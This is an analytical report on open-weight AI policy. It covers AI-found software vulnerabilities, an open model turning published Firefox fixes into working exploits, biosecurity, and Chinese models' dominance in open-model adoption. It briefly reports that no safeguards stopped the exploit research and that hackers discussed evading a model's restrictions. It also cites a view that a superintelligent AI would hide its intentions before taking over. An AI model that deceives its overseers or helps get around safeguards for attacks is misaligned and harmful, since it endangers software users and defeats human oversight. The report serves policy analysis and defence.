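Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain and many companies build on. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects with Mythos Preview, which flagged 6,202 possible flaws of high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of them and judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 severe flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a severe flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Across all severity levels, they had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws,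 or about 6 per cent, according to the copy of Anthropic's dashboard posted by Openwall (2026).

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low numbers. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days that security researchers customarily allow for a repair, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. If the first reason had been the main one, the count should have risen steeply over the summer. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed findings across 113 projects in Anthropic's public ledger. If the ledger and the May dashboard count the same things, known fixes had only about doubled. By then Z.AI had published the weights of GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, describe this as the arrival of the models that Project Glasswing was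 meant to get ahead of. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier.

Some of the reported flaws may not have needed fixing. VulnCheck found more withdrawn or duplicate findings in the ledger than fixed ones, so it doubts Anthropic's claim that over 90 per cent of the findings it checked were real. It cites Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, where only one of five Mythos findings proved to be a vulnerability. Five findings are too few to overturn a rate based on 1,752, but the withdrawn entries are stronger evidence against it. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, also found the data odd and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. He doesn't accept that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, the defenders' advantage came mostly from the organised effort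 and the money behind it, and they could have started without a restricted model.

Organisations that fix their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed to companies not having to wait for volunteers. Preparation time therefore helps organisations with spare engineers most. A developer that wants its delay to protect everyone else may have to pay for some of the repair work. Anthropic has formed a partnership to help open-source maintainers sort through reports.

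Z.AI also gave defenders a little time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access to GLM-5.3 during the two weeks before the weights came out. A maintainer needs about that long to patch one severe flaw.

### How quickly a published fix becomes an attack

A fix protects people only once they install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw is. The patch gap is the time between publishing a fix and getting it to users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether an open-weight model could exploit this gap. They gave GLM-5.3 only what was public when each new version of Firefox came out, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped.

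The model produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Once a user visited a web page, the attacker could read files on the user's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed the model 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. They described the work as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards, including Z.AI's, stopped them.

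The $1,000 leaves out preparation. Epoch's researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic test environment. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome browser without success, although they think better instructions or a stronger open model might change that. The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder. The researchers make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

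Even so, the result is bad for anyone who patches slowly. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, an earlier study of the same problem using Mythos Preview, also measured how long fixes take to reach users.

| Step | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker turns published Firefox fixes into an attack with GLM-5.3 | 12 to 48 hours | Ament and colleagues |
| Maintainer patches a severe open-source flaw | Two weeks on average | Anthropic |
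| Published fix reaches a Firefox release | 19 days (median) | Anthropic |
| Large organisation installs a fix | Many weeks or months | Anthropic |

Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, which may have shortened the 19 days, but a week is still several times longer than the attack took. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep security fixes private until they can ship them, and to move them from test versions to the main release sooner. Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update late, but that helps less if a model can work from the changed code alone. Keeping the code secret may not be enough either. In the Anthropic study, Mythos Preview built eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public.

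A delay can give defenders time to clear a backlog of old flaws, but every new fix starts another race between attackers and defenders, and these races continue after the weights are released. Defenders would probably do better to use the months to speed up patching and add protections that don't depend on any one patch. Anthropic recommends more secure default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and thorough logs. The programmer jyn, writing when a smaller version of GLM-5.3 came out, thought that frontier models could find and fix flaws across the industry in the time left, and that deploying the fixes was the hard part. An organisation that takes months to install an update is unlikely to reform its whole update process in four months.

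### Biology

Once a software fix exists, copying it to millions of machines costs almost nothing, but defending against a disease means making and distributing vaccines, drugs and equipment. In his July 2026 Anthropic statement on open weights, Amodei worries that capable models may let attackers quickly turn pandemic viruses into weapons using widely available materials, while defence would take several years at best. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines. If a defence took two years, a four-month delay would cover only a sixth of that time, and people would not be protected until vaccines were available. Amodei thinks testing should settle whether biology favours attackers this strongly.

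Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year of scientists identifying the virus, but producing and distributing them took much of the time after that. Some of the defences Toner lists also work before anyone knows which disease to expect. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, governments can stockpile protective equipment and monitor for outbreaks, and researchers can work on vaccines that protect against many strains.

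None of this requires access to the newest model, so defenders can begin as soon as they see the danger coming. In 2025, Toner concluded that the buffer for one such danger had already begun, because developers' own tests suggested that models were close to helping novices create known pathogens. Defenders have since had well over a year, far longer than the few months a single developer could add by holding back its weights. In this case, delay matters less than whether governments and companies act on the forecast.

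### Waiting for the first harm

Scott Alexander doubts that defenders will act before something goes wrong. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that the public hates paying to prepare for a threat but readily overreacts after it arrives. He concludes that campaigners should use their limited political influence on advance measures only where waiting for the first disaster would be too late. He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI is such a case, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. He doesn't think criminal hacking is, because he expects billions of dollars in damage to cause a panic and a ban on open weights long before the internet collapses. Alternatively, defenders with their own AI may cope, in which case a ban in advance would have given up the benefits of open models for nothing.

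Alexander applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism, with less confidence. Most attackers have been incompetent, and the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of such attacks by non-state groups is zero. AI should make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so he expects a small attack to alarm governments first. The main weakness, which he acknowledges, is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between those two points.

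A ban after the first disaster also can't retrieve weights already downloaded. It can stop the next model, so Alexander's approach works only if the models already public by then can't do much worse than the harm that prompted the ban. That is more plausible for hacking, where software makers can fix the flaws attackers exploit, than for a contagious disease. His argument is also mainly about persuading the public and governments, but Project Glasswing needed no new law, and companies can patch faster without waiting for a disaster or a political campaign.

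### Open models in defenders' hands

Delay also hurts some defenders, because it keeps a capable model from everyone outside the early-access group. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Z.AI had released it only the month before, so a longer wait would have left Hugging Face without it. Clem Delangue, the site's chief executive, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more.

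Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, calls this overstated. He says a ransomware gang, which locks victims' files and demands payment, can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Attackers did take up GLM-5.2 quickly. In June 2026, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around the model's restrictions. The same article quotes the security company Graphistry recommending the model to defenders.

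Delangue's claim rests on one incident at a company full of AI engineers, and the patching times above support Papadatos's view for slower organisations. Defenders might also get the same help from a closed model. Anthropic lets approved security professionals use its models without some of the usual restrictions, but having to apply first makes this of little use to someone already under attack. Both defenders and attackers can run an open model on their own computers without approval.

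## How did Chinese models become the usual base for open development?

Hugging Face's choice of a Chinese model in July 2026 reflected common practice. By then, people who work with open weights usually started from a Chinese family of models. Two years earlier, Meta's Llama had been the most common starting point. Chinese developers began publishing stronger open models in late 2024, and people moved to them over the following year. By February 2026, 70 per cent of new models adapted from an open one had a Chinese base. Other measures show a smaller lead, and American models are still more popular at some sizes.

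### How the lead changed hands

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 open language models and counts their derivatives, the new models people make by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting existing weights. The French company Mistral led first, with 57 per cent of new derivatives in December 2023. Meta took over with Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July, and its share peaked at 44 per cent in August. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 the next month and began to take share from both companies.

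The best Chinese open model also passed the best American one in Arena's user ratings in December 2024, when DeepSeek published V3. DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and it later became the most-liked model on Hugging Face. R1's success persuaded other Chinese companies to publish models. The *State of Open Source* report for spring 2026 (Hugging Face, 2026) notes that Baidu released nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 100 items in 2025. ByteDance and Tencent each published eight to nine times as many items as before.

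In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, which developers received badly, and Alibaba released Qwen3. The effect is clearest on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Llama models handled 37.4 per cent of traffic among the leading open models in January 2025, but by August they had dropped out of the monthly top ten. Llama 4 only partly explains this decline, because DeepSeek's models were already taking over, and their share reached 75.6 per cent in June.

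In July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, one of several capable Chinese models that came out that summer. At the end of the month, total downloads of Chinese language models passed those of American ones. OpenAI released gpt-oss a few days later, and it became very popular but did not reverse the trend.

| Measure | When Chinese models passed American ones |
|---|---|
| Rating of the best open model on Arena | December 2024 |
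| Total downloads of open language models | Late July 2025 |
| Total downloads of Qwen against Llama | September 2025 |
| Share of new models published in South Korea | 2026 |
| Weekly traffic on OpenRouter, open and closed models | Late April 2026, and every week since until at least mid-October |

Totals respond slowly because they include downloads from earlier years. In March 2025 the Chinese total was 97 million and the American total 177 million. Five months later the Chinese total was 23 million ahead, so new downloads must have favoured Chinese models well before July. The exact date is also uncertain because Lambert and Brand removed abnormal spikes from the data up to 10 July 2025 but not from later data, and the Chinese total overtook the American one just as this method changed. By March 2026 the Chinese total was 1.15 billion and the American total 723 million, a gap much too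 large for the change in method to explain.

Chinese models had therefore already become the usual base when Meta turned to closed models in April 2026. Chinese developers then extended their lead with GLM-5.2 in June and the 2.8-trillion-weight Kimi K3 in July. In five of the first seven months of 2026, the largest original American open model had fewer than 130 billion weights, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, Wallstreetcn's account of an August Hugging Face report. The largest Chinese model each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion.

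### Why people chose Qwen

Alibaba's Qwen models account for most of the Chinese lead. Lambert and Brand count 942 million Qwen downloads by March 2026, against 476 million for Llama. DeepSeek had far fewer, about 128 million in January, although its large models were used heavily through hosting services.

Alibaba releases Qwen models often and in many sizes, mostly under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use with few conditions. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the same August report, Hugging Face attributes Qwen's popularity to these practices. Frequent releases matter because interest in an open model lasts only about six weeks on average. The range of sizes lets a developer try an idea on a small model and move to a larger one without learning a new model family.

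When many people adapt a model family, it attracts more users, because newcomers find more ready-made versions, instructions and software for it. The Straits Times' *Alibaba’s AI models reach 3 billion downloads, outpacing Meta and Google* reports that Alibaba also sells Qwen through its cloud service to companies in South-east Asia and Africa, where many of its rivals have less reach.

### What downloads measure

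Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, including automated ones. A software team's tests may fetch the same small model many times a day. A company that downloads a large model once and serves it to a million customers from its own servers adds one to the count. The count also leaves out downloads from ModelScope, a similar Chinese site, so it probably understates use inside China.

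Models with fewer than 1 billion weights account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads, and models with more than 100 billion account for 1 per cent. One small model that helps search engines compare texts had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists fifteen notable releases from June and July 2026, which together had 4.3 million downloads in 30 days.

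Researchers therefore get quite different shares from the same site, depending on what they include.

| Source | What it counts | Chinese | American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford researchers | All downloads, August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Longpre and colleagues' data | Downloads during 2025 of models up to a year old | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | about 56% | about 35% |

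The Stanford figures, reported by The Decoder, are low, probably because they cover old models as well as new ones and include models with no clear nationality. Hugging Face says that models made by individual users and scattered groups account for about half of all downloads.

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, released the weekly download history of 851,000 models of every kind from June 2020 to August 2025. Counting only downloads in a model's first year excludes older popular models and shows what people are adopting now. According to The Decoder, the project's 2025 totals were 2.7 billion downloads for Chinese models and 1.7 billion for American ones. At the end of 2022, American models accounted for more than 60 per cent of downloads.

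Download totals for single model families are less reliable than the trend. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), who used the same project's data, put downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 at more than 500 million in 2025 alone. Lambert and Brand count 476 million for the whole Llama family over more than two years. Their filter for abnormal spikes may explain much of the difference.

Qwen had about 2.045 billion downloads on Hugging Face in 2026, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by CCPIT, a Chinese trade body. Google had 418 million, Meta had 227 million, and OpenAI had 329 million according to Adevărul's *China câștigă teren în cursa AI*, so Qwen had a little over twice their combined 974 million. Alibaba announced in August 2026 that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads, but that total covers every platform, so news reports that compared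 it with the Hugging Face figures for Google and Meta overstated Qwen's lead.

### Comparing models of the same size

A national total also doesn't show which country leads at each model size, which matters to someone choosing a base for a particular computer. Lambert and Brand list the most-downloaded models in seven size classes as of 23 May 2026. The table shows the leading Chinese and American model in each, with lifetime downloads.

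| Weights | Leading Chinese model | Leading American model |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B, 108 million | Gemma 3 1B, 36.5 million |
| 1 to 5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B, 206.8 million | Llama 3.2 1B, 68.6 million |
| 7 to 9 billion | Qwen2.5-7B, 133.8 million | Llama 3.1 8B, 152.4 million |
| 10 to 50 billion | Qwen2.5-14B, 37.6 million | gpt-oss-20b, 68.3 million |
| 50 to 100 billion | Qwen3-Next-80B, 15.3 million | Llama 3.1 70B, 21.6 million |
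| 100 to 250 billion | Qwen3-235B, 4.4 million | gpt-oss-120b, 37.8 million |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1, 24.8 million | Llama 3.1 405B, 20.6 million |

American models lead in four of the seven classes. Lifetime download counts favour old models, and most of the Llama downloads probably date from before the shift. Age can't explain the downloads of gpt-oss, which was less than a year old.

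To compare models of different ages and sizes, Lambert and Brand propose a Relative Adoption Metric. They divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

Here D is the number of downloads of model m after t days, and C₁₀ is the tenth-highest count in its size class b after t days. For example, Qwen3.5-4B had 166,000 downloads after a week. The tenth-ranked model of its size had about 24,000, so Qwen3.5-4B scored about 7.

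By this measure gpt-oss-120b is one of the most successful open models ever released. It scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super started at 17. Two strong Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7, scored below 1 for as long as Lambert and Brand tracked them. Lambert and Brand take this as a sign that American models remain relatively popular, and Lambert still thought so in October. But the Chinese GLM-5 reached 20 after a month, and DeepSeek V3.2 later became the fourth most-downloaded model of its size, so these few releases don't establish a preference for one country's models.

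### What people build on

The number of derivatives is a better guide to which model serves as a base, since someone has to choose a model and do some work on it to make one. Hugging Face lets uploaders tag the model that theirs came from. Lambert and Brand use these tags to count derivatives, leaving out models with five or fewer downloads and copies merely repackaged to run on home computers.

Chinese models were the base for 10 per cent of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70 per cent in February 2026. Europe's share fell from 58 per cent in January 2024 to 4 per cent. Qwen alone had 69 per cent in February 2026, and Llama had 11 per cent. That month may have been unusually good for Qwen, because Alibaba had just released Qwen3.5. Lambert and Brand put Qwen's usual share since May 2025 at 40 per cent or more.

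Under a looser definition, Qwen has more derivatives but a smaller lead. Hugging Face's August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. The Qwen figure was 2.6 times Meta's, which puts Meta at about 58,000, so Qwen had only slightly more than Google and Meta combined. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, and Hugging Face found over 200,000 in March when it included every model with a Qwen tag.

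Many of these derivatives involve little development. The August report mentions 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. These conversions help people use Qwen but involve no new training. If Hugging Face included them among the 151,448 derivatives, they make up nearly a fifth.

Most American open models above 100 billion weights released between January and July 2026 were built on Chinese ones, but this count has the same problem, since it includes compression, format conversion and adaptation to particular chips as well as fine-tuning. AMD uploaded many converted models of this size but published no original one. The few original American models included Inkling from Thinking Machines, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series and Trinity-Large from the start-up Arcee AI.

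Tags also depend on people disclosing what they used. Rakuten AI 3.0, partly funded by Japan's government, was the country's largest model when it launched in March 2026. People who inspected its configuration files found that it was built on DeepSeek V3. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes this case and two more national projects, one in Japan and one in Singapore, that use Qwen. Models that companies adapt and keep private do not appear on Hugging Face at all.

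The think tank Rockbridge Network Korea examined 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. It found that 49.3 per cent were built on a Chinese model, 35.9 per cent on an American one and 14.9 per cent on a Korean one, according to *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that draws on the Korean press. In 2023 the Chinese share was 1.2 per cent and the American share 79.5 per cent. The Chinese share was still only 22 per cent in 2025, so South Korean developers switched about a year later than the worldwide figures would suggest.

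### Traffic and spending

Routing services such as OpenRouter record the tokens that models process, which reflects actual use better than download counts do. Among the ten leading open models on OpenRouter, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8 per cent to 72.7 per cent in the 14 months to January 2026. Lambert and Brand had data only for those ten, so families with many moderately popular models may be undercounted. The calculation also excluded closed models, which probably explains why CNBC put Chinese models at just 6 to 13 per cent of OpenRouter use in February.

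Shares can also change within weeks. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it had 27.2 per cent of the tokens in Lambert and Brand's data.

By October, Chinese models were processing more tokens than open and closed American models combined. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* reports that Chinese models processed 86.7 trillion tokens in the week of 5 to 11 October, and American models 19.0 trillion. In early August, the figures were 34.3 trillion and 9.2 trillion, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings*.

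The October figures may exaggerate the gap between Chinese and American models. All models together processed 172 trillion tokens that week, but the newspaper assigned 66 trillion of them to neither country. The figures for individual models suggest that it counted only the ten most-used ones. If so, Chinese models had at least half the traffic, but the American share could be anywhere from 11 to nearly 50 per cent.

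OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. They are developers who want to switch easily between models, and many look for low prices. The data doesn't include banks that have contracts with OpenAI or hospitals that run Qwen on their own machines.

Price accounts for much of the difference between a model's share of tokens and its share of spending. Vercel runs a similar service for web developers. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that open-weight models from all countries handled 56 per cent of the service's tokens in August 2026, up from 13 per cent in April, but received only 14 per cent of the spending. On average, customers paid almost eight times as much per token for a closed model. Anthropic received 64 per cent of the spending.

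### Companies

There is less evidence about ordinary companies. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that large companies were beginning to look beyond American suppliers. An official at a South Korean start-up told The Korea Herald that the company used Qwen and DeepSeek mainly for services with many users, where running costs matter most.

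Chinese models save users less than their list prices suggest. The Rockbridge study found that output from Chinese models cost about one thirty-fourth as much as output from the leading models, but a complete benchmark run cost about a quarter as much. The Chinese models probably needed many more tokens to do the same work.

Companies can use both open and closed models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a September report by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, that found seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese open-weight ones. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, thinks customers decide whether to pay for a closed model separately for each kind of work. The Linux Foundation found that closed providers took 96 per cent of model revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, when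 Chinese open models already led in downloads. A company might therefore use Qwen for routine work, such as sorting messages, and still spend most of its AI budget on Claude.

### The partial American return

In October 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open and Reflection AI released Beam, giving developers their first strong American alternatives in some time. By Lambert's count, the best Western open model would otherwise have ranked behind more than twenty Chinese ones. He estimates that the two releases roughly halved the performance gap between the best American and Chinese open models. In his view, American models had been largely irrelevant to people who needed the best open performance, and they were now relevant, though still behind. Mistral Large 4, a European model, performed at about the same level, with an index score of 38 against Muse Spark Open's 39.

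These models were competing with Chinese ones released in July and August. The stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November and probably widened the gap again. The models were also too new to tell from download or derivative counts whether people would build on them. Muse Spark Open's licence makes it a less convenient base than most Qwen models. Lambert writes that licences have not yet determined which models people adopt, but he considers complicated ones an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win users back.

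## Does delay hand the open ecosystem to Chinese developers?

Many supporters of open weights say that a Western developer that holds a model back loses users to Chinese developers. They reason that builders choose the best model they can download. Others then write software and instructions for that model and publish adapted versions, which makes it more convenient for the next builder. By the time the Western developer releases its weights, most builders have settled on another model. The delay has also protected nobody, because the Chinese weights were available the whole time.

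The safety point holds whenever a rival has already published an equally dangerous model. The rest of the argument is about how people choose a base model, and there is now enough adoption data to check it.

### Who makes the argument

Mark Zuckerberg made this argument most prominently, in the essay Meta published on 10 August 2026. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) quotes his warning that any policy slowing American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk while foreign models race ahead. He had government reviews in mind, and in July he had complained that even a 30- or 60-day review is harmful in such a fast-moving field (Quartz, 2026). But users face the same wait if the company causes the delay, and Meta took 66 days to publish the weights it had promised in the essay.

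Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* points out that the flexible rules Zuckerberg wants for open models would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic. He also gives a reason unrelated to China. In The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026), he objects to the idea that an extreme concentration of power is the only safe path.

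The industry had made a similar case in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Microsoft organised the letter and 235 organisations signed it, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). At the time, the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. The letter warns that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas", but it also acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

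Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, doubts that the letter's signatories acted on principle alone. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and companies such as Replit, which build products on other people's models, want cheaper models. OpenAI may have wanted to keep the government from deciding which models it can offer. OpenAI and Google both signed while keeping their strongest models closed, and the letter includes no request for developers to publish anything sooner. Anthropic did not sign. Amodei also opposed a ban but disputed the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

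Others worry mainly about American influence. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* argues that restricting American open weights would probably not slow China and would steer the rest of the world toward Chinese models. Investors including the venture capital firms Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz make the same case, the latter in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026). Lambert, whose data this side of the debate relies on, campaigns for American open models through his ATOM Project, and his company, Interconnects AI, signed the July letter.

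AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) objects to delay for a different reason, which is that everyone could end up renting capable AI from a few large companies. Good open models from Chinese developers make that less likely, so the outcome that alarms the investors would partly solve this problem.

### Did withholding cause the shift?

Chinese models took the lead in quality in late 2024 and in downloads by mid-2025, while Meta was still openly releasing its best models. Meta did not turn to closed models until April 2026. In January 2025, The Japan Times (2025) described DeepSeek as a test of Zuckerberg's plan to make an American open model the foundation for new products. The Greek business site OT (2026) reports that the reception of Llama 4 led Meta to change its strategy. Meta's loss of users therefore seems to have helped cause its withdrawal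 from open release, but the argument requires the withdrawal to have caused the loss.

In 2025 Meta delayed Llama Behemoth, its largest planned open model. Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* quotes Zuckerberg's promise that year to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Outsiders can't know whether Behemoth would have won users back. But DeepSeek already had three quarters of the traffic among leading open models on OpenRouter by June, so Behemoth's absence can't have started Meta's decline.

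The broader claim that withholding the best models helped Chinese developers is harder to dismiss. For most of this period, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had better models than any with open weights, and any of them could have released the best open base model. If one had done so in 2025, Chinese models might not have become the usual base. But these companies also withheld their best models in 2023 and 2024, when Mistral and Meta led in open models. Withholding gave other developers an opening, and Chinese developers took it because their models improved.

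Four Western releases show how little openness or punctuality settles by itself.

| Model | Release of the weights | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | April 2025, at launch | Llama's share of leading open models' traffic on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January to zero by August |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025, after a postponement of a few weeks | 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, against 6.1 million for the next model of its size |
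| Grok 2 | August 2025, about a year after launch | 7,813 downloads in a month |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 2026 | After 60 days, 11 times the downloads of the tenth-ranked model of its size at the same age |

Llama 4 was open from the start, but developers thought it was poor. OpenAI published gpt-oss days after downloads of Chinese models had moved ahead. If delay hands the open ecosystem to Chinese developers, that should have been too late, but gpt-oss still became one of the most popular open models. Lambert and Brand count 79 million downloads of OpenAI's open models between July 2025 and spring 2026, compared with 118 million for DeepSeek's.

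gpt-oss looks less successful as a base for other models. Lambert and Brand say that, from May 2025 to March 2026, most new derivatives that did not use Qwen were built on models from Meta, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, and they do not list OpenAI. Many people evidently run gpt-oss, but far fewer seem to build on it, which is some evidence that builders had settled on other models. However, OpenAI published it in only two sizes, so builders who wanted a smaller model had to look elsewhere anyway.

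### Better models, or more sizes?

The developers of the strongest Chinese models don't have the most users, so builders are not simply choosing the best weights. In February 2026, six small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, had 32.9 million downloads, slightly more than the 32.8 million for all the models from Z.AI, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. Most people building on open weights want something small enough to adapt and run cheaply, and Alibaba offers 66 versions of Qwen3 alone.

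This weakens the case against delay considerably, because a developer has safety reasons to hold back only its largest models. It can publish small models immediately and the large one later. For example, Nolan reports that in August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of models that can run on a laptop, which it distilled from the larger Muse Spark. However, a small model trained on a dangerous one may pick up some of its abilities, and some builders choose a model family because they can move to a bigger version later.

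Price matters less than one might expect, at least for models people use through a hosting service. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that a 10 per cent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. But the comparison does not hold quality constant, and better models tend to cost more, so it can't show how users choose between equally good models at different prices.

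Others blame policy. Ramaswamy and Perault think that talk of licences and bans after ChatGPT's launch in 2022 discouraged American developers from publishing their models. By their own account, though, the government became friendlier to open models in 2024 and 2025, when American models lost the lead. Meta published Llama 3 and 3.1 in 2024, before much of that change. In a report carried by the radio station WDEZ, Zuckerberg instead blames restrictions on training data, which he says American developers face and foreign ones do not.

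Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* also describes a legal obstacle. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid other companies to train competing models on their outputs, but Chinese developers allegedly do so anyway and then release the resulting models. American developers can then legally learn from those models. Thinking Machines, for example, used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of Inkling. If data or distillation explains the Chinese lead, releasing American models earlier would not have prevented it, because the American open models would still have been weaker.

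### The cost of changing models

Whether a late release can attract users who have already adopted rival models depends on how hard it is to switch. On a service like OpenRouter, switching can be as simple as changing the model's name in the settings. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) examined three new models on that service and found that use of each jumped soon after release and levelled off within a few weeks. Popular apps also used several models at once. A developer that releases late in this market loses some months of use but can still win customers with a better model.

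Switching takes more work for a builder who has fine-tuned a model. The builder can reuse the training examples but must repeat the training, test the new model and perhaps change the hardware. An adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to modify one model, generally won't work on another. However, builders also have to do most of this work when they upgrade within a family. A company that moves from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 has to train and test again, and it could consider an American model at the same time with little extra effort.

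*State of AI* provides the most direct evidence on whether early users stay. It grouped users by the month they started using a model and counted how many were active in later months. Most groups shrank quickly, but about 40 per cent of those who began with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active five months later. The researchers think that the first model to solve a difficult problem keeps its users because they build their systems around it. Llama 4 Maverick never gained a lasting group of users.

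This is only weak support for publishing early, because the models with loyal users were closed. DeepSeek, the most successful Chinese developer on OpenRouter in that period, had trouble keeping a stable group of users, although some left and later came back. Users may also have stayed with Claude and Gemini because nothing better appeared in those five months. The study covers one platform and leaves out models that people run on their own computers, where replacing a fine-tuned base would be hardest.

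Llama was the most common base for new derivatives in the second half of 2024, and AI Frontiers put its total at 140,000 in August 2025, close to Qwen's 160,000. New builders still moved away from Llama despite that stock of adapted models and experience. Yet Lambert and Brand found that Llama and Google's Gemma each still had about 10 per cent of new derivatives despite few recent releases, so some builders do stay. Qwen's lead may last longer than Llama's because Alibaba keeps releasing new models, but these figures are no evidence that an early lead lasts by itself.

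### What the West would lose

Suppliers of base models may gain influence over how people build AI. According to Just Security, the leading country is likely to shape security, technical standards and trust, and Ramaswamy and Perault add norms to that list. Neither article names a standard that Chinese developers have set through open weights, and the common software for running models works with many model families, including American ones. Influence over content is easier to see, because an adapted model keeps the base model's behavior, including its avoidance of certain subjects, unless the builder trains that behavior out.

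Dependence on future releases is the more serious worry. Sequoia Capital accepts that a company with a downloaded copy of Qwen can keep running and changing it without permission. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, the company's products would keep working but gradually fall behind. The risk depends on how quickly someone else could supply a substitute. Llama's decline suggests builders would switch quickly if a good alternative existed.

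Using a model is also different from being under its developer's control, though people alarmed about Chinese models often confuse the two. Alibaba can't switch off a copy of Qwen on a hospital's servers in Ohio, and the copy sends no patient records to China. AI Frontiers notes that customers of a closed service have only the provider's promise of privacy. People who use a Chinese developer's own app don't get the protection of running the model themselves. Sequoia Capital adds that having the weights doesn't prove they contain no hidden behaviour.

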